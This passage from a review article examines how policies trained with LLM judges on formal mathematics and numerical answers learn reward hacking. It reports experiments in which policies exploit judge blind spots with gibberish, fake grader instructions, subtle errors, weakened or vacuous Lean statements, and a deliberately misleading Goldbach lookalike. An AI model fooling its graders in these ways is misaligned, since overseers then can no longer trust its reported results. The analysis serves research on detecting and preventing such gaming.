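With one acceptance in eight, A is about 2.5. With six in eight, it is only about 0.54. (The +2.65 in the earlier example comes from dividing by 8 instead of 7.)

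The next table adds the penalty for a rejected answer. Its last column gives the average advantage of a wrong pattern that the judge accepts 30% of the time, assuming the group's acceptance rate stays fixed.

| Accepted in group | Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Average for the 30% pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.47 | −0.35 | +0.49 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.62 | −0.54 | +0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.94 | −0.94 | −0.37 |
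| 6 of 8 | +0.54 | −1.62 | −0.97 |

The sign changes where q reaches 30%. Training makes a pattern more common when the judge accepts it more often than the group average, and less common otherwise. On easy problems most of the group is correct and accepted, so even a fairly successful trick is accepted less often than average. On hard problems the average is low, so a mediocre trick can exceed it.

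Policies in autoformalisation are often in this position. Before training, Huang and colleagues' model passed both of FormaRL's checks on only 4% of ProofNet problems, so a pattern that passed both 10% of the time would have been well above average. MathForm's developers deliberately chose hard problems. The formula for A assumes a yes-or-no reward, so it doesn't apply directly to the continuous judge score in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*. But GRPO still compares each score with the others in its group, so a weakened statement can be reinforced for scoring slightly higher than seven bad ones.

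Rad and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. They compare training to natural selection, since kinds of answer that earn above-average rewards become more common. If the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, their equations predict that the wrong ones will die out and that noise affects only how long this takes. When they trained a model to write Python with artificial noise in the reward, accuracy rose or fell as the equations predicted. On this account, FormaRL's judge should easily be good enough.

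In their basic model, all wrong answers have the same false-positive rate, and the policy must produce a correct answer some of the time. If the policy can occasionally write a faithful statement, and the judge accepts such statements 77% of the time, as FormaRL's did, training should eventually favour them over a wrong pattern accepted 30% of the time. If the policy can't formalise the problem at all, it produces no faithful statements that could displace the wrong pattern.

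### Lyu, Zhao and Qin's experiments

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts what a policy will exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked the answers but did not affect training.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, nearly all from a collection that an earlier study had used to fool judges. None contains real mathematics. Some are meaningless characters, some just assert that the answer is correct, some imitate instructions to the grader, and some begin a solution and then stop. The researchers measured each judge's false-positive rates by showing it an example of every pattern on 471 problems.

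The policy produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, far too few for training to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with the patterns. They made three versions, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third, so its frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judge. Before reinforcement learning began, they sampled each version to measure the frequencies and recorded every pattern's exposure.

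The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs combined four judges with the three policies on a hard and an easy set of problems. The original model solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy problem five to seven times. Nine runs tested three more judges on the hard set. The other three were controls that started from an unseeded policy. Each run lasted 300 steps with 256 responses per step. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong, accepted responses showing it had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

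Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs, and in 5 it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

Ten more runs tested predictions the team had recorded in advance. In six, the fine-tuning data contained only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The other four repeated main runs with one pattern masked, meaning a rule rejected it whatever the judge decided. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited.

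| Prediction based on | Main runs | Two-pattern runs | Masked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

Lyu and colleagues chose the two-pattern and masked runs because exposure and a single factor gave different predictions for them, so only the main runs give a fair idea of how often false-positive rate fails. False-positive rate also does well at predicting which patterns a policy will exploit at all, which is an easier question. In the 24 runs with the original four judges, an exploited pattern ranked above an unexploited one 94% of the time by false-positive rate and 97% of the time by exposure.

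A judge's overall accuracy was a misleading guide to whether policies would exploit it. Fine-tuning one of the judges raised its accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also made it more likely to accept some of the patterns. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

#### Hard and easy problems

Exploitation occurred in 7 of 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 matching runs on easy problems. Some patterns on the easy set started with as many as 9.4 rewards per step and didn't spread, while on the hard set 1.92 was enough for a pattern to spread.

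The judges accepted 14.7% of the patterned responses on both sets, so they weren't stricter on easy problems. But early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of those to easy ones. By the formula above, an accepted answer so had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. The two sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

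Difficulty also matters outside training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents that could cheat at puzzles generally did so more often as the puzzles got harder. Those agents weren't being trained, so the formula can't be the reason.

#### Timing

A pattern with twice the exposure took off in about half the time. The first patterns to be exploited had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand, which suggests that training may need a few hundred examples before a pattern can spread. If the same fit held for formal statements, the dropped condition in the hypothetical example would take off around step 23 and the tautology around step 134. These step numbers are only illustrative, because the fit comes from 12 runs on a different task.

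#### Masking one pattern

Two of the masked runs blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This did not change which pattern became dominant, because the policy had been exploiting a different one.

The other two runs blocked the original winner. In one, the pattern with the next-highest exposure took its place, as predicted. In the other, the pattern ranked third by exposure won instead of the predicted successor. The judge accepted the predicted successor 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the successor had almost no advantage. In both runs, blocking the winner delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

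Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that accounts for this by replacing the false-positive rate, f, with f − q, where q is the group's acceptance rate, and scaling the result. Like exposure, this score ranked every winner first in the main and two-pattern runs, but it better predicted that patterns on easy problems wouldn't spread.

#### Later takeovers

In six runs, a second exploited pattern spread after the first, and in each case the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once one pattern makes up most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only something the judge accepts more often can become more common.

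In the hypothetical example, the dropped condition could therefore spread first and the tautology could then replace it, since the judge accepts 40% of tautologies. Faithful statements could replace both if the judge accepts 77% of them and the policy can still write them. In one of the two-pattern runs, however, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate could not replace the other because it had already disappeared from the policy's output.

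### From numerical answers to formal statements

The judges in Lyu and colleagues' study had a much easier task than a semantic judge. They were given the correct number and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. A semantic judge usually has no reference statement and has to work out what both the English and the Lean mean. Its blind spots and the patterns that exploit them are therefore likely to be different.

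Another limit is that the policy exploited nothing without seeding in any of the three control runs. Even a judge that always accepted all 14 patterns would have given the unseeded policy fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, about 70 times below the lowest level at which a pattern was the first to take off. The amount of seeding needed isn't extreme, though. *Countdown-Code* (Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning data with about 1% hacking examples was enough to make hacking reappear during reinforcement learning.

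This limit matters less for weakened statements, because formalisers already write many of them. At GPT-5's rate, a step of 256 statements would include about 120 partial ones. A judge that accepted 1.6% of those would reward 1.92 per step, the level at which exploitation began in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. To reach that level with vacuous statements, again at GPT-5's rate, the judge would have to accept 34% of them. Both percentages would be higher after removing statements that don't compile, and 1.92 may not be the right level for this task.

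Some judges were almost impossible to fool. One small model, trained to check answers and give a direct verdict, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A recent 35-billion-parameter judge had essentially one weakness. Lyu and colleagues left out another recent model because its weaknesses were too slight for any pattern to spread. These results show that a good enough judge can prevent this kind of exploitation on numerical answers. FormaRL's judge, which checked formal statements, was much less strict and accepted about 6% of corrupted ones.

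Policies have also exploited judges without any seeding. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same fine-tuned judge that Lyu and colleagues later found so vulnerable. After about 450 steps the training reward suddenly rose, but GPT-4o's scores for the same model showed no such rise and then fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long gibberish. Lyu and colleagues' controls used a smaller policy and stopped at step 300, so they might have missed something similar.

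*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) trained another 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using a fixed copy of the model as the judge, and tested four sets of judging instructions. The policy learned to exploit the judge under the three less explicit sets. Under the most explicit set it did not, and it improved about as much as it did with an exact checker. Exploitation can therefore arise without seeding, and the same judge can be safe or unsafe depending on its instructions.

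### Whether subtle errors come first

In Wang's experiments on school arithmetic, the judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, which makes the setup closer to autoformalisation in one important respect. The policies were fine-tuned only on correct solutions but then learned to write fluent solutions with mistakes. Wang found no special words or symbols that triggered acceptance. In one solution that the judge accepted, every step is right until the last, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

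With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy improved by about 5 percentage points, so the training method itself could work. The judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to fool than a good semantic judge.

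The difference between these results and the gibberish in Huang, Zeng and colleagues' study fits the exposure account. A judge that has the correct answer, 41, will nearly always reject 31, so an ordinary mistake has almost no exposure and only strange outputs can be wrongly accepted. A judge that has to check the reasoning itself will miss many ordinary mistakes, which the policy makes all the time. Most semantic judges are of this second kind.

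*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect subtle errors to appear first. The team gave a judge a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and measured how long the policy took to exploit it. In six of the eight settings, this took between 68 and 478 steps. The policy sooner exploited features that tended to appear in good answers early in training, apparently because training reinforced them along with the good answers. In the other two settings, the policy did not exploit the feature during the run, and the team suspects that the features were too rare. A statement with one condition missing looks much like a faithful statement, so training on faithful statements could easily make this error more common too.

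The strongest evidence against this prediction comes from programming. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write short programs and rewarded them for passing tests known to miss errors. The missed errors are natural blind spots, because the tests accept the same wrong program every time. Zhang planned the main analyses in advance and trained a matching set of models with much more thorough tests.

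The models earned rewards for wrong programs from the first steps, but over 400 steps their share of all rewards stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. In the main family, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new problems, these models scored only 0.2 points below those trained with thorough tests. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, so overly strict grading doesn't fully explain the false rewards. A check before training had already identified the problems that would produce the false rewards.

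The patterns in Lyu and colleagues' study work on any problem, so each reward for one makes the model more likely to use it on every problem. A wrong program that passes weak tests usually works on just one problem, so rewarding it teaches the model little about other problems. This could explain why the false rewards that Zhang measured didn't grow. Like Lyu's patterns, a conclusion of `True` can be used for every theorem, just as FormaRL's policy settled on one statement when it had no judge. Dropped conditions would spread to other theorems if the policy learned to leave out whatever is hard to express in Lean, but probably wouldn't if it made a separate mistake on each theorem.

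A test on formal statements would have to measure the exposure of both kinds of error before training and then count the errors during training. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples per policy for each set of problems, and simple rules could recognise their patterns. Simple rules can also find a conclusion of `True`, but finding a dropped condition requires comparing each statement with its source, which the judge does unreliably.

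## The view that a person has to read the statement

Many working mathematicians want a person who knows both the subject and Lean to read the statement and every definition it depends on, however accurate the semantic judge is. If they are right, the consistency check can help sort candidates but cannot establish what a statement means.

### The grounding regress

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives the most general argument for this view, taken from the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 criticism of program verification. Suppose someone wants to check mechanically that a Lean statement matches the sentence "if n is odd, 8 divides n² − 1". A mechanical check compares two formal objects, so the sentence needs a formal version of its own. Someone then has to confirm that this new version matches the sentence, which is the original problem again.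 Kallel and El Louadi call this the grounding regress. It can only end when a person decides, without a formal check, that a formal statement means the same thing as the sentence.

The argument rules out a formal proof of faithfulness, but it has less force against a semantic judge, which reads the English directly and gives a fallible opinion, much as a person does. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that benchmarks for autoformalisation depend on pairs of statements that people matched by hand. That is a good reason for people to set the standard, but it doesn't mean a person has to read every statement.

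### Translating a proof and translating a text

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) add a result from the theory of computation. They first distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation.

In one kind of task, someone has already translated the theorem's statement correctly, and an AI system has to turn a written proof into Lean. It succeeds if Lean accepts the proof, whether or not the Lean proof follows the written one. For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct roots, and it compiled, which confirmed that the theorem is true even though the written proof is wrong.

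The other task is to translate a whole text, including its definitions and statements, without changing its meaning. The reward C · S is meant to encourage this for single statements, and the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues is about this task.

### An easy identity with a hard question inside

Their example begins with a numbered list of polynomials with integer coefficients. A textbook author picks the polynomial with number e, written p_e, and defines n_e as the least natural number n for which the equation

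p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1.

The identity holds for every number, so we only need to check whether r_e is a number. Since r_e is the least n for which the equation has no solution, it is undefined if the equation has a solution for every n. For example, r_e is undefined for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is always a solution.

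A Lean version of the example compiles even though the source's n_e doesn't exist. It defines n_e with Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The set is empty here, so n_e is 0 and r_e is 1, and the identity has a one-line proof.

A translator that never makes this mistake must be able to determine whether n_e exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial once there are nine or more unknowns. The condition has the form "there is an n such that, for all x₁, …, x_k, the polynomial isn't 0". Logicians rank such conditions by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. The halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, is on the first level because its condition is just "there is a step at which the program stops". The existence of n_e is on the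 second level, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem would fail on some polynomials.

Bastounis and colleagues then change the definition of n_e to add more alternations. Each added alternation raises the problem by one level, and there is no highest level. This is why they call faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem". More exactly, it is harder than any problem on a finite level of the ranking.

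#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a verdict that none exists, and that is right for every polynomial on every level. It doesn't apply to a translator that may say "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would have to say so in many cases. A judge could do something even simpler and reject any definition that uses `sInf` unless the file also proves that the set isn't empty. With this rule, the judge would reject some sound definitions but would never accept the mistranslation above.

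Bastounis and colleagues also assume that a translator should refuse the text if r_e is undefined. A careful human formaliser would more likely make the existence of n_e an explicit hypothesis or ask the author what was meant.

The theorem applies to people as well as machines, because no mathematician has a method for deciding these questions. It shows that no translator can be perfect on every possible text, but one could still be nearly perfect on textbook exercises, since most of them don't involve an undecidable question. For example, every term in "if n is odd, 8 divides n² − 1" makes sense for every integer.

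The mistranslation is more relevant to ordinary statements than the theorem is. Lean functions often return a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves the value undefined, so a statement that relies on the default can compile with a different meaning. A reader or a judge can learn to look for these defaults.

### The Navier–Stokes objection

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It published a paper with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and found differences.

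One difference is in Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which bounds the derivatives of one function, up to order m, by those of another. The paper needs derivatives of the second function up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs them up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. The orders differ because the two proofs sum different infinite series. The paper and the Lean code also use different formulas to bound the pressure, and different arguments for them.

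This objection is about whether the code matches the paper. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, have little doubt that the solution is right, largely because of the Lean proof, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The extra derivative doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but it does matter to someone who takes the Lean check as evidence for Lemma 8.6 or wants to train a model on the paper and the code as a matching pair.

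The comparison is also some evidence that a model can do this kind of reading. Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT that they were worried about Lemma 8.6 and asked it for discrepancies. It found the extra derivative in under four minutes, whereas they call their own checking "delicate and highly time consuming". The prompt named the lemma, though, which made the search much easier.

Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole in the problem. Neither a person nor a model can resolve this dispute by comparing the Lean code with the official wording, because the disagreement is about the wording.

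### How much a reader has to read

An expert can usually check a short statement easily. According to Xena, any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the error in the mis-stated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparing the headline statements in the OpenAI papers with those in their Lean code also reveals which papers' code doesn't state the main theorem. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a more recent case. OpenAI's Lean code proves that one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture exists, while the six papers released with it contain broader claims, including that there are infinitely many.

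A person has much more to read when Mathlib lacks the definitions. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, whose statement alone requires more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of that code contain the definitions that the statement depends on. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit none of the theorem's infinite families. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

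Kallel and El Louadi measured the same problem in ten results that OpenAI released with Lean code in August 2026. OpenAI put the statements in separate files, which contain only 0.26% as much text as the proofs. But those files also introduce 218 new definitions for 38 theorems. This is the same problem as the redefined `Odd` in the first section, on a larger scale. OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed", so models did the recorded reviewing.

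One of the ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups, was still in dispute four weeks later. Critics said that the groups in the proof fail a condition that the conjecture requires. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the Lean statement includes this condition, defined in the standard way. If so, and if the other definitions in the file are right, Lean's check of the proof answers the criticism. Kallel and El Louadi think the right specialist could read the 223-line statement file in an afternoon, though certifying its 22 definitions could take days. They found no public record of a specialist doing either.

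The clearest practical case for human readers is a project by Meta. In spring 2026, Meta announced Lean translations of 26 mathematics textbooks, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Other models did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read parts of the result. According to the project's paper, 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but one reader couldn't find any without a fatal error. Another reported that the results proved in the algebraic geometry part were exactly the ones already in Mathlib. These are forum comments, not a systematic count, but they describe gross errors that the automatic checks missed.

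Readers don't yet have an agreed procedure for checking a statement. Rute (2025) complained on the Lean community's forum that Lean has no clear notion of correctness for adversarial cases and no guidance on using it to verify a contentious theorem. Kallel and El Louadi suggest giving each result one of four labels. The lowest means only that a kernel has checked the proof. The second means that the authors have also put the statement in a separate file for inspection. The third requires a named expert to audit the statement, and the highest also requires someone to argue in print that the statement matches the source.

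### A Goldbach statement that 3 and 3 can satisfy

The even Goldbach conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a Lean statement that looks like this claim but is much weaker. A statement of that form, with a proof, looks like this:

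```
theorem goldbach_lookalike (n : ℕ) (heven : Even n) (hn : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". The numbers p and q are genuine primes, and n is any even number from 6 upwards. The only change is at the end, where p + q = n has become (p + q) − n = 0.

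The equations (p + q) − n = 0 and p + q = n are equivalent for integers, but not for the natural numbers used here. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so (p + q) − n is 0 whenever p + q is at most n. The statement therefore requires only two odd primes whose sum is at most n, and 3 and 3 always work. When n is 20, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0, so the condition holds even though 3 + 3 isn't 20.

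Karazoupis submitted the statement and its proof to Comparator Live, a checking tool from the Lean project, and both passed all six of the tool's kernel checks. The proof has no gaps and adds no axioms. Karazoupis then used ordinary integer arithmetic to test the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers. The pair adds up to only one of them, 6.

As Karazoupis says, the experiment reveals no fault in the kernels, because the theorem they accepted is true. Running six kernels instead of one gives no extra protection here, since all six check the same statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a milder, accidental case on its own website, where six kernels accepted all 26 Lean files but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files prove.

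The experiment doesn't measure how many readers or judges would miss the change. A Lean expert would probably notice a subtraction of natural numbers in a three-line theorem, and at least one research team already instructs its judge to look for this error. The same subtraction would be much harder to find in a definition among thousands of lines.

### Human readers also make mistakes

The mathematician Terence Tao describes an example in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026). He was working on a project to formalise results about prime numbers, and GitHub Copilot had translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) into Lean. The translation divided 3 by 2 as natural numbers, which gives 1, so the term became n¹. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof quickly proved the resulting statement, and someone noticed only later that it was the wrong one. Tao blames the error on not reviewing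 the translation carefully enough.

Slower and more careful projects have had similar problems. Flyspeck was a large human effort to prove formally that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the familiar way of stacking oranges. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2017 paper that found a misplaced quantifier in Flyspeck. The density bound contains a constant c that was meant to be the same for every arrangement, but the actual statement allowed a different c for each. Human-written benchmarks also contain errors.

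A person's verdict also requires trust from anyone who hasn't read the statement themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until one has studied them oneself. Believing a result because another expert had approved its statement would also be an appeal to authority.

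These mistakes weaken the claim that human reading is a final test, but they don't show that models read better. That depends on how often people and models are wrong and whether they miss the same errors.

### A hard proof as evidence for its definitions

Axiom's proof of its theorem is a reason to trust the definitions behind it, even if nobody has checked them. Xena argues that the proof is by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups. If the Lean definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described another group, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it.

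This works only for errors that make a statement false. A definition loose enough to fit many groups would therefore go unnoticed, as the error in Tao's inequality did at first. The Goldbach statement is the extreme case, since the error is the only reason its proof succeeds.

The difficulty of the proof is therefore evidence about whether the formal statement is faithful. A one-line proof of a problem that has been open for centuries strongly suggests that the statement is wrong, while a long proof that needs the theorem's known hard steps suggests that it is right. Most training problems are much closer to routine exercises than to the classification of finite simple groups, and the proof of a routine exercise is weak evidence either way because the faithful statement may also be easy to prove.

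### Reading doesn't scale to training rewards

Kallel and El Louadi describe the shortage of readers with two rates. If a certified result costs *g* to generate, a laboratory can produce *budget/g* of them. If a competent reading takes *a* hours and the field has *H* expert hours available, people can read *H/a* results. OpenAI reported that its August results cost under $2,000 per problem, and *g* is still falling. Kallel and El Louadi see nothing that would lower *a* or raise *H* within a few years, although they expect more mathematicians to learn Lean over the coming decades.

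The gap is far wider in training. FormaRL's run was small but still produced about 10,300 statements. At five minutes per statement, grading them all would take one reader around 860 hours, or five months of full-time work, and training would have to pause before each update until the grades were ready. A larger run could not use human grading as its reward.

People can still read a sample. At the same speed, reading 400 accepted statements would take about 33 hours and would estimate the accepted-error rate to within 5 percentage points. An error pattern in 1% of accepted statements would appear only about four times in the sample, so a reader might not recognise it as a pattern.

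People can usually spare the time to read the statement of a single important theorem, and some Lean users avoid the problem by writing the statement themselves. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes top-level theorem statements with as little AI help as possible and lets AI work on what comes after.

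## How often LLM judges accept wrong statements

The dispute over the reward C · S is partly about how often semantic judges accept wrong statements, which researchers can measure. If judges almost never do, a policy has little to exploit and few statements need a human reader. Published rates range from about 1% to more than 70%. The judges differ, but much of the spread comes from differences in the kinds of wrong statements tested.

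### What the rates measure

A judge's recall is the share of faithful statements it accepts. Its specificity is the share of wrong statements it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share it accepts. Anyone who trains on the accepted statements or builds a library from them cares more about precision, the share of accepted statements that are faithful. The accepted-error rate is 1 minus precision.

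Precision depends on both the judge and the statements. The table shows how a judge with 90% recall and 90% specificity would classify 1,000 statements.

| Wrong statements among the 1,000 | Faithful ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 810 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 10% |
| 900 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |

In general, if a share e of the statements is wrong and the judge has false-positive rate f and recall R, the accepted-error rate is

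e · f / (e · f + (1 − e) · R).

A low accepted-error rate on easy problems therefore says little about hard ones, where a policy gets most statements wrong.

### Seven methods on three datasets

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) report the broadest comparison, of seven methods on 1,189 labelled pairs of English and Lean statements. The pairs come from three datasets. One, FLMF, is from their own project to formalise a reference work on special functions, such as the gamma function. The others are ProofNet and an earlier release of the *Beyond Compilation* benchmark.

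GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 judged each pair directly, first one at a time and then in batches of 16. LeanScorer uses a model, here GPT-5.5, to grade each component of a statement separately. FormalAlign is the trained scoring model from Lu and colleagues' paper. The combined check adds mechanical tests to two model-based comparisons and rejects a statement if any part fails. Each cell gives the accepted-error rate, followed in brackets by the share of correct statements the method flagged as wrong.

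| Method | FLMF (61% wrong) | *Beyond Compilation* (30% wrong) | ProofNet (56% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined check | 4.8% (45.1%) | 1.9% (38.4%) | 9.2% (14.7%) |
| LeanScorer | 10.8% (54.4%) | 4.0% (31.4%) | 12.6% (27.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% (17.6%) | 4.4% (11.4%) | 14.8% (8.0%) |
| GPT-5.5, batches of 16 | 22.2% (13.2%) | 5.6% (10.6%) | 19.6% (4.3%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.0% (12.1%) | 9.2% (3.3%) | 21.4% (0.6%) |
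| Opus 4.6, batches of 16 | 35.2% (11.0%) | 15.7% (8.2%) | 26.0% (2.5%) |
| FormalAlign | 42.1% (75.8%) | 35.3% (63.3%) | 80.0% (97.5%) |

GPT-5.5 accepted between 9% and 10% of the wrong statements both on FLMF (28 of 289) and on the dataset in the middle column (10 of 106). It looks more than three times as reliable in the middle column because that dataset contains fewer wrong statements. Opus 4.6 accepted 22% to 25% of the wrong statements on each of the three datasets.

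Batching cut the cost of GPT-5.5 from 3.6 to 1.3 cents per statement, but it raised the accepted-error rate of both models on every dataset. FormalAlign did no better than chance on ProofNet, where 16 of the 20 statements it accepted were wrong. With a looser threshold, it accepted 312 statements, of which 185 were wrong.

The combined check had the lowest accepted-error rate everywhere, but it flagged many correct statements. That suits a library, where someone can review the flagged statements. In training, faithful statements that were flagged would receive no reward. The check also costs about 30 cents per statement, so grading a run as small as FormaRL's would cost around $3,100, compared with about $370 for GPT-5.5 alone.

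The FLMF data favour the combined check because the numerical or vacuity test originally found 76 of the 100 wrong statements taken from the project's own log of corrections. The labels in the middle column come from GPT-5.2, not from people, so GPT-5.5's score there partly measures agreement with an older model from the same company.

Those labels also contain errors. When experts reviewed the statements that the combined check had flagged, they found defects in 61 of the 245 that the dataset labels correct. In 18, the Lean was a mistranslation. In the other 43, the English source was faulty, so a judge was arguably right to accept a literal translation. The combined check accepted three wrong statements in this dataset, and all three had an ambiguous source or a wrong label. On ProofNet, the experts found only two defects among statements labelled correct. However, they reviewed only flagged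 statements, so a defective statement that the combined check missed would still count as correct.

### Deliberate errors and natural errors

Judges looked much better in earlier measurements. In 2025, Huang and colleagues tested FormaRL's judges on human-written statements that a language model had altered, for example by adding, removing or changing a condition or a conclusion. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead collected mistakes that models had made while formalising competition and university problems. Its benchmark has 250 correct statements and 250 wrong ones. Of the wrong ones, 50 don't compile, and people confirmed that the other 200 are wrong. The table gives false-positive rates for the two judges that appear in both papers and for DeepSeek-V3, FormaRL's main reward judge.

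| Judge | Altered miniF2F statements | Altered ProofNet statements | Models' own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.8% | 20.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 9.2% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4% | 6.5% | not tested |

The problems and the judging instructions also differ between the papers, so the kind of error can't be the whole explanation. But the same pattern appears in the FLMF data, where the judge and its instructions are held fixed. Of the 289 wrong statements, Mei and Douglas made 160 by deliberately corrupting correct ones, and the other 129 were natural errors. GPT-5.5 accepted 5 of the deliberate errors (3%) and 23 of the natural ones (18%). Opus 4.6 accepted 12 of the deliberate errors (8%) and 60 of the natural ones (47%). The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, since many of the natural errors had gone unnoticed for a while. Still, a judge that passes a test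 on deliberate errors may be much worse at catching the mistakes a policy makes.

In FormaRL, Huang and colleagues measured recall by treating ProofNet's human-written statements as correct, and DeepSeek-V3 accepted 76.8% of them. Chen and colleagues later found errors in 38.5% of ProofNet's human-written statements, so a perfect judge would have accepted only 61.5%. Even if DeepSeek-V3 accepted every correct statement, it must also have accepted about 40% of the wrong ones, which is at least six times its false-positive rate on altered statements. This estimate is rough, because the two papers may have used slightly different versions of ProofNet and the 38.5% includes differences of convention.

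Human-written research mathematics is no more reliable as an answer key. Mei and Douglas report 184 translation defects in RLM25, a collection of 621 statements from six Lean projects, including one on Fermat's Last Theorem.

The most useful number for assessing reward hacking would be a judge's false-positive rate on weakened and trivial statements alone, but the available test sets rarely provide it.

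| Test set | Source of the wrong statements | Deliberately weakened or vacuous statements? |
|---|---|---|
| FormaRL's judge test | A model altered human statements | Some, but the results don't separate them |
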